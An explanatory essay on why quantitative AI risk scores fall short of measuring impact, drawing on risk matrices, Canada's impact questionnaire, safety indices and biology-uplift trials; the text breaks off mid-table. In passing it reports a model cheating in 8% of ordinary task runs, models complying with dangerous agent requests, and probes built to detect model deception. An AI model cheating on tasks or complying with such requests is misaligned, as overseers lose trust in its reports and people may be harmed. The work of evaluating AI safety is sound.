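# Limits of quantitative AI risk scores, and what a broader assessment adds

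## What is an AI risk score, and how does it differ from impact?

An AI risk score is a number or grade meant to express how much risk an artificial intelligence (AI) system poses. Several kinds are in use. Canadian federal departments score systems that will make or support administrative decisions by adding up points from a questionnaire. Privacy officers rate how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. Developers and outside researchers run AI models through fixed sets of test questions and publish the results as percentages. Regulators, buyers and developers use these scores when deciding whether to allow a system and under what conditions.

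A system's impact is everything its use changes for people, institutions and the environment, good or bad, intended or not. Most risk scores cover only a small and fairly specific part of that, so readers need to know which part.

### Risk, harm and impact

Most official definitions of risk combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The European Union's AI Act defines risk this way. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it similarly but adds that the consequences of an event can be good as well as bad.

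*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards that define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it covers opportunities too. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A delayed product launch is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under Guide 51. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 for advanced AI because, they argue, protecting life and physical integrity comes first there.

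GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot the British government launched in May 2026, illustrates the difference between the terms. In two earlier public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The tax expert Dan Neidle reported misleading answers during testing, including wrong guidance on who is eligible for tax-free childcare, according to The Times, as cited in Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

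The chatbot's tendency to misstate an eligibility threshold is a risk source, something that can lead to harm. Harm occurs when someone relies on a wrong answer, such as a parent who believes the wrong figure and does not apply for money the family was due. The risk combines the likelihood of that harm with the size of the loss. The impact would include the lost money, but also the chatbot's other effects. Some parents would learn of an entitlement for the first time, the queue on the telephone helpline would be shorter, and a claimant without a smartphone might find that the helpline has closed.

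The Government Digital Service has claimed 90% accuracy in tests, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. If that rate had held across the 26,000 pilot questions, about 2,600 answers would have been wrong. That count treats a wrong form number the same as a wrong eligibility threshold, and it doesn't show how many people acted on either.

### The model, the system and the company

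People often speak of a model's risk when they mean a system's. The model is the trained network, while the system also includes its tools, safeguards, interface and users. GOV.UK Chat illustrates the difference because its builders changed the model but kept the product. It began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude model. Its answers draw on about 80,000 pages of government guidance. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) describes other parts of the system, including prompts to check the original guidance and a filter for personal information.

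Testing the model alone misses all of this. The Open Data Institute compared answers from several general-purpose models, including a version of Claude, with official government sources. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, many answers were correct, but quality varied a good deal on specialised questions, and the models attempted every question even when the result was incomplete or wrong. These results are a reason to examine GOV.UK Chat closely, but they don't show how well it performs, since its guidance pages may or may not fix the problem.

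Users are also part of the system. When Social Security Scotland, the Scottish benefits agency, gave people scenarios to try on a bot, the answers varied with how each person phrased the question. A test with one fixed wording per question would miss this variation.

Scores for the company that makes a model are a further step away from impact. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine AI developers. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven experts gave the grades after reading evidence on 37 indicators. Only four of these are models' results on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of the others concern the company's conduct, such as whether it protects whistleblowers or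 lets outsiders test a model before release.

When GOV.UK Chat changed models, it moved from a company graded C to one graded C+, but the difference in grades is no evidence about the childcare answers. The institute also treats its benchmark indicators as a minimum and acknowledges that they do not capture some harms, such as self-harm linked to chatbots and effects on education and the environment. Grading conduct is still worthwhile, because a developer that invites outside testing is more likely to find its faults.

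### Five kinds of number

Five kinds of number serve as risk scores. For each it helps to separate what somebody observed from what somebody inferred.

Canada's government calculates risk scores from a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation. The resulting percentage places a project in one of four impact levels, which determines what the department must do. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one claims-processing system, the score was 30, which meant Level 1 and no requirement for peer review. The score comes from a project team's answers about purpose, data and design. Using it to assign an impact level means inferring that projects with certain features do more damage once in service. The tool therefore records features that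 tend to go with impact rather than impact itself. Departments first complete it at the start of design, before there is a system to observe.

A likelihood-times-severity score starts from a particular harm. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a report that outside contractors wrote for the European Data Protection Board, includes a worked example about a chatbot for customer queries. The board notes that the report does not necessarily reflect its official position. The contractors rate eight privacy risks, such as a data breach, from 1 to 4 on seven criteria for probability and eleven for severity, then use a grid to assign each risk a class. All eight are classed as "High". The ratings are fictitious and serve as an illustration, but the mixture of inputs is realistic. An assessor could look up how often people use the system, but how robust it is, or how reversible a harm would be,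 is largely a matter of judgement. The likelihood and the severity are both inferences. The ratings are also ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between steps, and combining them into one number raises further problems.

The 90% accuracy of GOV.UK Chat is a test result. The observation is fairly solid because certain inputs produced certain outputs, and a grader marked them by a rule. The first inference is that the result also applies to the questions claimants really ask. A test may also have low construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is named after. A high mark for "safety" could reflect little more than a tendency to refuse awkward questions.

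Researchers can also take measurements inside a model. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers collect these numbers over many examples they have already labelled honest or deceptive, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and apply it to new text. They observe the numbers and how often the probe agrees with their labels, but they infer that the probe has picked up deception itself rather than some feature that happened to go with it in the examples. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that, in research on models' inner workings, "detection is not prevention." A similar limit applies to the benefits chatbot. A probe might flag answers that have no basis in the guidance, but the flag would protect a claimant only if something then held the answer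 back.

Modelled expected harm comes from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how harm would come about, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. Ziosi and colleagues point to two 2025 proposals, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, that adapt risk management practices from nuclear power and aviation to advanced AI. A very crude risk model of the chatbot might assume 26,000 questions, one wrong answer in ten, one missed payment for every twenty wrong answers, and £500 lost each time:

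26,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × £500 = £65,000

Only the first two figures are based on evidence, and the error rate comes from tests. The other two are guesses for illustration. If the true rate of missed payments were between one in a hundred and one in five, the total would be between £13,000 and £260,000. A range like this, given with a stated degree of confidence, is called an uncertainty interval. Unlike a questionnaire total or an accuracy figure, the estimate is in units of harm, but it requires more inference.

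### Why people want numbers

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022), a paper from IBM Research, made an early and sensible case for scores. It addressed the problem that organisations often have to judge a model that somebody else built, with no access to the developers and no record of their work. The paper proposed that an inspector examine the model as it stands and write a report, as a home inspector does for a buyer. At a minimum, the inspector would send inputs to the model and examine the outputs; access to the training data would allow a deeper look. The paper named five areas in which usable metrics already existed: predictive performance, fairness, privacy, resistance to deliberate attack, and explainability.

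A standard metric lets a buyer compare two models that different firms built by different methods. An auditor can repeat the measurement and, if the metric is reliable, get the same value. A regulator can also set a limit on the metric. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of US law, which caps the kilowatt hours a refrigerator may use in a year. When they wrote, AI rules mostly prescribed processes and documentation. New York City had gone further and required independent bias audits of hiring algorithms, with published results, but it set no threshold for passing.

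The proposal is dated in places, and many of its examples are models that predict creditworthiness or prices. Its five areas were deliberately chosen so that an assessor can measure them with only the model and its data, which means the assessor would never meet the people the model affects, such as claimants. Piorkowski and colleagues recognized this gap. They counted more than 70 fairness metrics, warned that any measurement discards information, and wanted qualitative inquiry alongside the numbers. They say less about a weakness in the analogy with house inspection. House inspectors can draw on long experience of which damp readings lead to rotten beams, but nobody has comparable experience with AI models.

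### Why AI risk is hard to measure

NIST's framework, which is now under revision, lists the main difficulties in measuring risk, and most of them apply to the benefits chatbot. The Government Digital Service did not build the model it uses, and a developer may measure risk differently from the organisation that deploys its model, or may not disclose its method. New risks can emerge after launch, so somebody has to keep looking for them. There is no consensus on reliable metrics, and NIST warns that metrics can be too simple, open to gaming, or insensitive to differences between groups of people. Measurements taken early in a system's life may not match later ones, and laboratory results may not match daily use. Many models are opaque. Where a system replaces or supports human work, an assessor also needs to measure how well people did that work. For benefits advice, that might be the error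 rate of the telephone helpline, but the comparison is awkward because helpline staff can ask a caller questions that a chatbot may not.

NIST also cautions that an inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. An agency under pressure to launch may treat a missing measurement as evidence that the system is safe, and an opponent of the system may treat it as proof of danger. Canada's questionnaire leans towards the optimistic mistake, because departments are instructed to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A team that knows little about its system can therefore end up with a lower total than a team that knows a lot. Departments must complete the form again before the system goes into production, but this corrects the problem only if they have found out the answers by then.

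### From internal state to impact

Each of these numbers measures a step in the same chain. An internal state of the model may produce a behaviour in a test. That behaviour may recur in use, where it may cause harm, and the harm is part of a wider impact that also includes benefits and side effects.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes a related sequence in safety engineering terms. A measure captures an attribute of one component of a system, such as the distribution of its outputs. A hazard exists when that attribute falls outside its expected range, and harm is the adverse experience that someone may have as a result. Rismani and colleagues sorted 791 measures from 257 computing papers by the component each one assessed, counting some measures under more than one component. They found that 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, while 25% assessed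 the interaction between users and output, which is closer to where people experience harm. Their main search ended in August 2023, so these proportions may have changed.

Each later link needs its own evidence. Even if a probe detects when the chatbot's model has no basis for an answer, an assessor still needs a test to find out whether the model then gives wrong answers, and records of actual use to find out whether claimants ask such questions in words that trigger the error. To learn whether anyone lost money, someone has to follow up with the claimants or compare what they claimed with what they were due. The wider impact includes people who never used the chatbot. NIST points out that the communities a system may harm are not always its direct users. For example, a family whose adviser repeated the wrong childcare threshold over the telephone would not appear in the chatbot's records.

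## What is lost when several judgements are combined into one number?

Most risk scores combine several judgements, such as how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, or how a model performed on five different tests. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining them, and a different rule can change which of two systems looks more dangerous, even when everyone agrees on the inputs.

### Multiplying ratings

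In many organisations, an assessor rates a risk's likelihood and severity, each from 1 to 5, and multiplies the two ratings to get a score. The scores are usually displayed in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a colour or priority in each cell.

The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. An assessor could relabel the five steps 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 without changing their order, but this would change the products. Under the usual labels, a risk with ratings of 3 and 3 scores 9, and a risk with ratings of 2 and 4 scores 8. Under the new labels they score 9 and 20, so their ranking reverses even though the risks are the same.

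Multiplication has a clear meaning for real quantities, since a probability times a sum of money is an expected loss. Suppose an organisation defines its bands in those terms. Likelihood band 2 covers 1–10% and band 3 covers 10–30%. Severity band 3 covers losses of $100,000 to $1 million, and band 4 $1 million to $10 million.

| | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
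|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 12% | $110,000 | 3 × 3 | 9 | $13,200 |
| System B | 9% | $9 million | 2 × 4 | 8 | $810,000 |

System B's expected loss is about 61 times System A's, yet B gets the lower score. The example is deliberately extreme, with A near the bottom of both its bands and B near the top. But the bands are wide enough to allow such cases. A risk rated 3 and 3 could have an expected loss anywhere from $10,000 to $300,000, and one rated 2 and 4 anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million.

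All the judgements in this example are correct, and the bands have exact limits. Adding the ratings would be slightly better than multiplying them, because each step on the severity scale multiplies the loss by ten, and on such a scale the sum of the ratings roughly follows the expected loss. But A and B would then tie at 6, which would still hide the 61-fold difference between them.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

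In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined how general such failures are. By then, national and military standards had helped spread risk matrices to fields as different as counter-terrorism and highway construction, but few researchers had rigorously tested whether the matrices improved decisions.

Cox found that typical risk matrices have poor resolution. They can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%, and they can give identical ratings to risks of very different size. In the worked example for the European Data Protection Board, all eight of a chatbot's privacy risks came out as "High", so a privacy officer with the budget to fix two of them could not use the ratings to choose which two.

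Matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains why. The matrix has severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, each running from 0 to 1. Risks with the same expected harm lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a more severe event must be less probable to give the same product. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow such a curve. Wherever two neighbouring cells have different ratings, some risks in the higher-rated cell are therefore smaller than some in the lower-rated one.

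Risk matrices give the worst results when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the likelier harms tend to be milder. For example, suppose a 2-by-2 matrix divides each axis at 0.5, so that a risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. If each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75, every "medium" risk has a lower expected harm than every "low" one. A risk with values of 0.35 and 0.40 is "low", with an expected harm of 0.14, while a risk with values of 0.65 and 0.10 is "medium", with an expected harm of 0.065. Using the matrix to decide whether a "medium" or a "low" risk is larger would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

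A perfect line is an extreme case, but the Eight to Late post notes that a mix of frequent small harms and rare large ones is common. For example, a benefits chatbot might misquote a form number every day but expose a claimant's file once in several years.

Cox also asked what would make a matrix at least roughly consistent with expected harm. The minimum requirement is that every risk in the top category (red) should be larger than every risk in the bottom category (green). It follows that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one, so the matrix needs at least three colours. Cox added that a small increase in probability and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks should get equal colours at the two extremes. The only three-colour scheme for a 3-by-3 matrix that meets all three requirements has green along the left column and the bottom row,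 red in the top right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

The bottom row holds the least likely events, so a consistent 3-by-3 matrix of this kind marks them green however severe they are. An assessor who worries about a rare AI catastrophe may want the most severe cell in that row to be red. That choice is defensible, but it gives rare disasters more weight than their expected harm would.

### The case for matrices

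Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but finds matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting complex data. Talbot also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example of how to define them, and that the paper does not properly describe likelihoods. Better definitions would help where two people read the same category differently, but they would not prevent reversals, which occurred above even though the bands had exact limits.

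A matrix is more defensible when nobody treats its output as a quantity. In a comment on the Eight to Late post, Glen Alleman described how a crewed spaceflight programme used one. For each class of risk, such as propulsion, the programme defined the five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms. A board then gathered the data on each active risk, placed the risk in the grid and updated the master schedule with the work needed to reduce it. The grid gave the board a reason to discuss propulsion, and the board based its decisions on that discussion.

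An organisation that rejects a crude score may have to rely on intuition instead. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that simple scoring models can outperform intuition, provided that somebody checks their predictions against what happens. An organisation could check its matrix by recording which harms occurred and comparing them with the earlier ratings. Without that check, it has little reason to prefer the matrix's ranking to an experienced person's. Even a good ranking isn't enough for setting a budget, according to Cox, because the categories alone can't determine efficient spending. A red cell doesn't show how much risk a particular fix would remove or what the fix would cost.

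### Averages, worst scores and rare disasters

Averaging is more common than multiplying for test results and company grades. Suppose two systems are marked out of ten on four dimensions, with ten the safest. One has 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the other has 7, 7, 7 and 7. Both average 7. In the first system's average, three small advantages cancel one serious failing. If that failing is in privacy, the system's high accuracy does not help the people whose records leak.

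Averaging also assumes that the steps on each scale are equal. The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which makes the step from F to D worth as much as the step from B to A.

An assessor who scored each system by its worst dimension would give the first system a 1 and the second a 7. This method needs less arithmetic and fewer assumptions, since it uses only the order of the marks and the judgement that a 1 for privacy is comparable to a 1 for accuracy. But it ignores every mark except the lowest. A system with four marks of 1 ties with the system that has three 9s, and a developer who fixes three of the four failings does not raise the score. The method is also sensitive to measurement error. The lowest of many marks is often low partly by chance, so adding tests tends to lower the score even when the system has not changed.

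One compromise is the harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down sharply. HiveTrace uses it to rank content filters. The harmonic mean would give the uneven system a 3 and the even one a 7.

Combining scores can also give some qualities more weight than others without anyone choosing the weights. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. If five of eight benchmarks mainly measured refusal, a plain average would give refusal five-eighths of the weight.

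An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, and it can hide a disaster in the same way. A system that loses £100,000 every year has the same expected annual loss as one with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing £1 billion. A large organisation could budget for the steady loss, but the second system would probably run for decades without a loss and could then ruin its owner with a single one. It is also hard to know whether the chance is really 1 in 10,000. Reporting the largest plausible loss beside the expected one would at least show that the two systems differ.

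### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment adds points instead of multiplying ratings. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat publishes the number of risk questions and the maximum score for each area:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
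| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 100% |

The impact area covers, among other things, people's rights, health and economic interests, and how reversible the decision is. It carries slightly fewer points than the area about data. A project that scored all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would total 31%, which the tool labels "moderate impact". No real project would score this way, but the example shows how much low scores elsewhere can dilute a grave effect on people.

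The other 41 questions concern mitigation. Four of them, worth 10 points, cover consultation, and 37, worth 67 points, cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a project earns at least 80% of the 77 available points (62 in whole points), the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting percentage determines the level: I up to 25%, II from 26% to 50%, III from 51% to 75%, and IV above 75%.

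A project with a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III, "high impact", if it has 61 mitigation points. With 62, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. That one point matters because the level determines the type of peer review and how much humans are involved in decisions. Any project with a raw score from 87 to 99 can drop a level in the same way.

The deduction does not depend on whether the safeguards address the project's main risk. A department could qualify by earning all 67 points for data quality, fairness and privacy, without earning any for consultation. Some reward is sensible because it encourages departments to plan safeguards early, and 15% is modest. A project with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III however many mitigation points it earns. Anyone can redo these sums, because the scoring rules are public and departments must publish their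 results. An outsider who thinks the sharp cutoff at 62 points is a mistake can therefore show exactly how it affects scores.

The weights have changed over time. An earlier text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions worth 126 points, and its area on the system had one question, worth no points. That area now has nine questions worth 17 points. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. Revising the tool is good, but it makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. The Government of Canada has published one result with a raw score of 27 at Level 2, while the claims-processing system scored 30 and was at Level 1, probably because the departments used different versions.

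### Two published indices

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. Both rates matter because a model that refused everything would get the top score if only refusals counted. The company combines the two rates in a mean that gives refusals more weight.

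The weight given to each judgement can decide the ranking. If one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 85% and answers 90%, the second leads by 87.5 to 77.5 with equal weights. If refusing harmful requests counts three times as much as answering harmless ones, the two tie at 86.25. If it counts four times as much, the first model leads by 88 to 86. A bank choosing a customer-service assistant and a laboratory worried about weapons could reasonably want different weights.

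The company also chose which harms to count. It started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, as well as data privacy, where much depends on context. This makes the index easier to defend, but it also gives the missing subjects a weight of zero, so a high score is no evidence that a model treats people fairly. The company also chose how testers would access the models. They use proprietary models through the developers' own services but run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without safety filters. A determined attacker might use the models this way, but an operator who adds filters to an open-weight model would be running a different system from the one tested.

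The Systemic Risk Index lets users change how results are combined into a score. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They gave the models each item in altered forms, such as reworded or set in a simulated workplace. A higher score means safer behaviour. Users can see the average over all the altered forms, or a "worst-case" score that averages the model's lowest result on each item.

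Using worst-case scores instead of averages lowers the models' scores by between 14 and 37 points and changes their order. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36, 50 and 49 respectively. The Llama model's score depends much more on how a request is phrased than the other two models' scores do, which an operator with thousands of users would want to know.

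The overall grades also hide differences between areas. In one view of the dashboard, xAI scores 59.6 and the Chinese developer Z.ai scores 59.3, and both get a C+. But xAI is ten points ahead on cyber offence and about seven points behind on manipulation. Z.ai would rank above xAI if the two were ranked by their worst area.

A slider adds capability to the calculation, on the reasoning that risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how it behaves. The formula is

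score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of the model's general capability, and w is the weight that the user chooses, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a strong model has a safety score of 88 and a capability of 60, while a weaker model has 72 and 20. At w = 0 the strong model leads by 88 to 72. At w = 0.5 it trails by 59 to 76. The order flips when w is about 0.22, and no test result can tell the user which side of that point to choose.

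Emmerson and colleagues checked whether their rewriting had changed the questions. A human judge found that 83% of 96 sampled rewrites kept the original harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. The worst-case view is especially vulnerable, because one bad rewrite can determine an item's lowest score. The team also surveyed 21 dashboard users. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

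Testing a model repeatedly raises a similar choice between reporting an average and a worst case. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models as agents on 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Each model tried each request five times. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, but it complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If every run had carried the same independent chance of compliance, the second figure would have been about 95%. The model apparently complies readily with some requests and consistently refuses others, which neither percentage shows alone.

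Some publishers don't combine their results into one score. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, lists separate results for each risk. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, it gives a 5.7% chance that one attempt will break the safeguards against chemical misuse, and reports that the model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. An average of those two percentages would have no obvious meaning. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, instead averaged six tests into a single Risk Index from 0 to 100, as described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A single figure is easier for a newspaper to report, but separate results are more useful to a buyer worried about one harm.

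### How far assessors agree

All these calculations take the inputs as given, but two assessors may supply different ones. Cox argued that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, so different users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. If a fault would usually cost $50,000 and occasionally $5 million, one careful assessor might rate the usual case and another the $5 million case.

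According to *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026), AI teams typically get broad guidance on likelihood and impact, then rate risks mainly by intuition and their own analysis of the case. A high rating may delay a launch, which gives teams a reason to rate low. Later estimates also tend to move towards the first one mentioned, so people in a meeting may appear to agree only because one of them spoke first.

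Their remedy is a list of 64 observable factors. An assessor asks whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application is new, and how often bias incidents have happened before, instead of asking how likely one is. Two people should find it easier to agree on whether a test took place than on a probability. But somebody must still decide how many points each answer is worth, and because the points are added together, strengths can offset failings, as they do in Canada's questionnaire.

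Emmerson and colleagues measured agreement on a narrower task, in which two people independently graded 95 model responses. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.82 means that the raters agreed on 91% of responses. Two AI graders agreed with the human raters nearly as well overall, with kappas of 0.78 and 0.79, but their kappas fell to 0.66 and 0.71 on manipulation.

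That is good agreement, but only on whether a single response meets a written standard. Rating a whole system also means deciding which harms to consider, how people will use it and how much each harm matters. There is little direct evidence on how closely independent teams agree about those decisions. Canada's questionnaire reduces discretion by fixing the questions and the points, but its rule for unknown answers still allows two honest teams to reach different totals. A useful trial would give several teams the same system and documents, and compare their levels as well as their totals. Even perfect agreement would not test the combining rule, because any two assessors who place Systems A and B in the correct bands will agree that A is the greater risk.

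## Does a test score show how much harm a system will do?

A single test result avoids the problems of weights and averages, but it still has to stand for something outside the test. A virology test shows only how a model answered a set of questions. Concluding from a high score that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon takes several further inferences. Biology is a good field for checking those inferences because researchers have tested AI there with written questions, in trials on computers and in a working laboratory.

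### What a test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits they could not observe directly, such as personality. "Safety" and "dangerous knowledge" cannot be observed directly either.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks about practical laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a format that gives four to ten statements per question, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Guessing rarely works, since a question with ten statements has 1,024 possible answers.

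The test seems to be a sound measure of practical virology knowledge but a much weaker measure of danger. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Its written questions also describe the problem in an expert's terms, whereas a beginner with a dish of dying cells has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. Some developers use only part of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the text-only questions, omitting the 172 of 279 that need images. It describes the result as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

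Few benchmarks come with such a clear statement of their limits. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks*. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and narrowed them down by keyword, with an AI model and then by hand. Twenty-nine experts assessed the 445 benchmarks that remained. Nearly all had a weakness in at least one area:

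| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions in the review were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Reusing data causes less obvious problems. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model handles larger ones. The model may also be remembering answers if the questions appeared in its training data.

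Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define what they are measuring, exclude other skills that might affect the score, choose representative tasks and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, report uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and explain why the test is valid for its purpose. The review itself involved a good deal of judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some that developers rely on for safety decisions.

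In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability. A developer could therefore present a higher score as progress on safety when the model had only become better at answering questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks using two ideas from psychology: tests of the same quality should agree with each other, and tests of different qualities should not agree too closely. In related work, the UK AI Security Institute studied eight safety benchmarks and found three separate factors behind the scores.

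However, if scores on a test of dangerous knowledge rise with general capability, that may not be a flaw in the test, because a more capable model may actually be more dangerous.

### From a capability to a harm

Even a perfectly valid capability test would measure only a risk source. Harm also requires someone to use the capability and a route to a target whose defences are too weak. An attacker using a model that is good at finding software flaws still has to choose a company, reach its network, find a machine that nobody has updated and do the damage before the staff notice. With the same model and the same score, a company that installs updates within a day may suffer nothing, while one that takes six months loses its customer records.

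*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that risk modelling should move beyond isolated measures of capability and represent how people, organisations and technology together produce harm. The paper also assesses whole systems. A score for the model alone can understate the danger. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), software that lets a model plan, call on other tools and act on the results can make it more capable than it is alone, and can provide help that the model alone would have withheld.

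Jackson and colleagues also describe a framework in which both competence and incompetence are sources of hazards. The childcare error in GOV.UK Chat is an example of incompetence, and a model that knew the benefit rules better would do less harm of that kind. So a higher capability score can mean more harm or less, depending on which harm the assessor is considering.

### Novices on computers and in the laboratory

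By 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the written Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions within the experts' own specialities. The test did not measure whether people without training could use that knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues studied this with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading AI models. On the virology test, novices with the internet alone averaged 5.1%, and those with AI averaged 27.7%. Experts without AI had averaged 22.2%.

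The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten of the novices, none with a science background, took the written tests, and the other 47 did longer tasks that required programming.

Across all the tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, a large gain. Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage.

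The laboratory trial had a different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

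Participants received objectives but no instructions. They first had to show they could measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble specified pieces of DNA, and to produce a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. A fifth task involved measuring RNA. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks.

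| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, average score | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | not reported |
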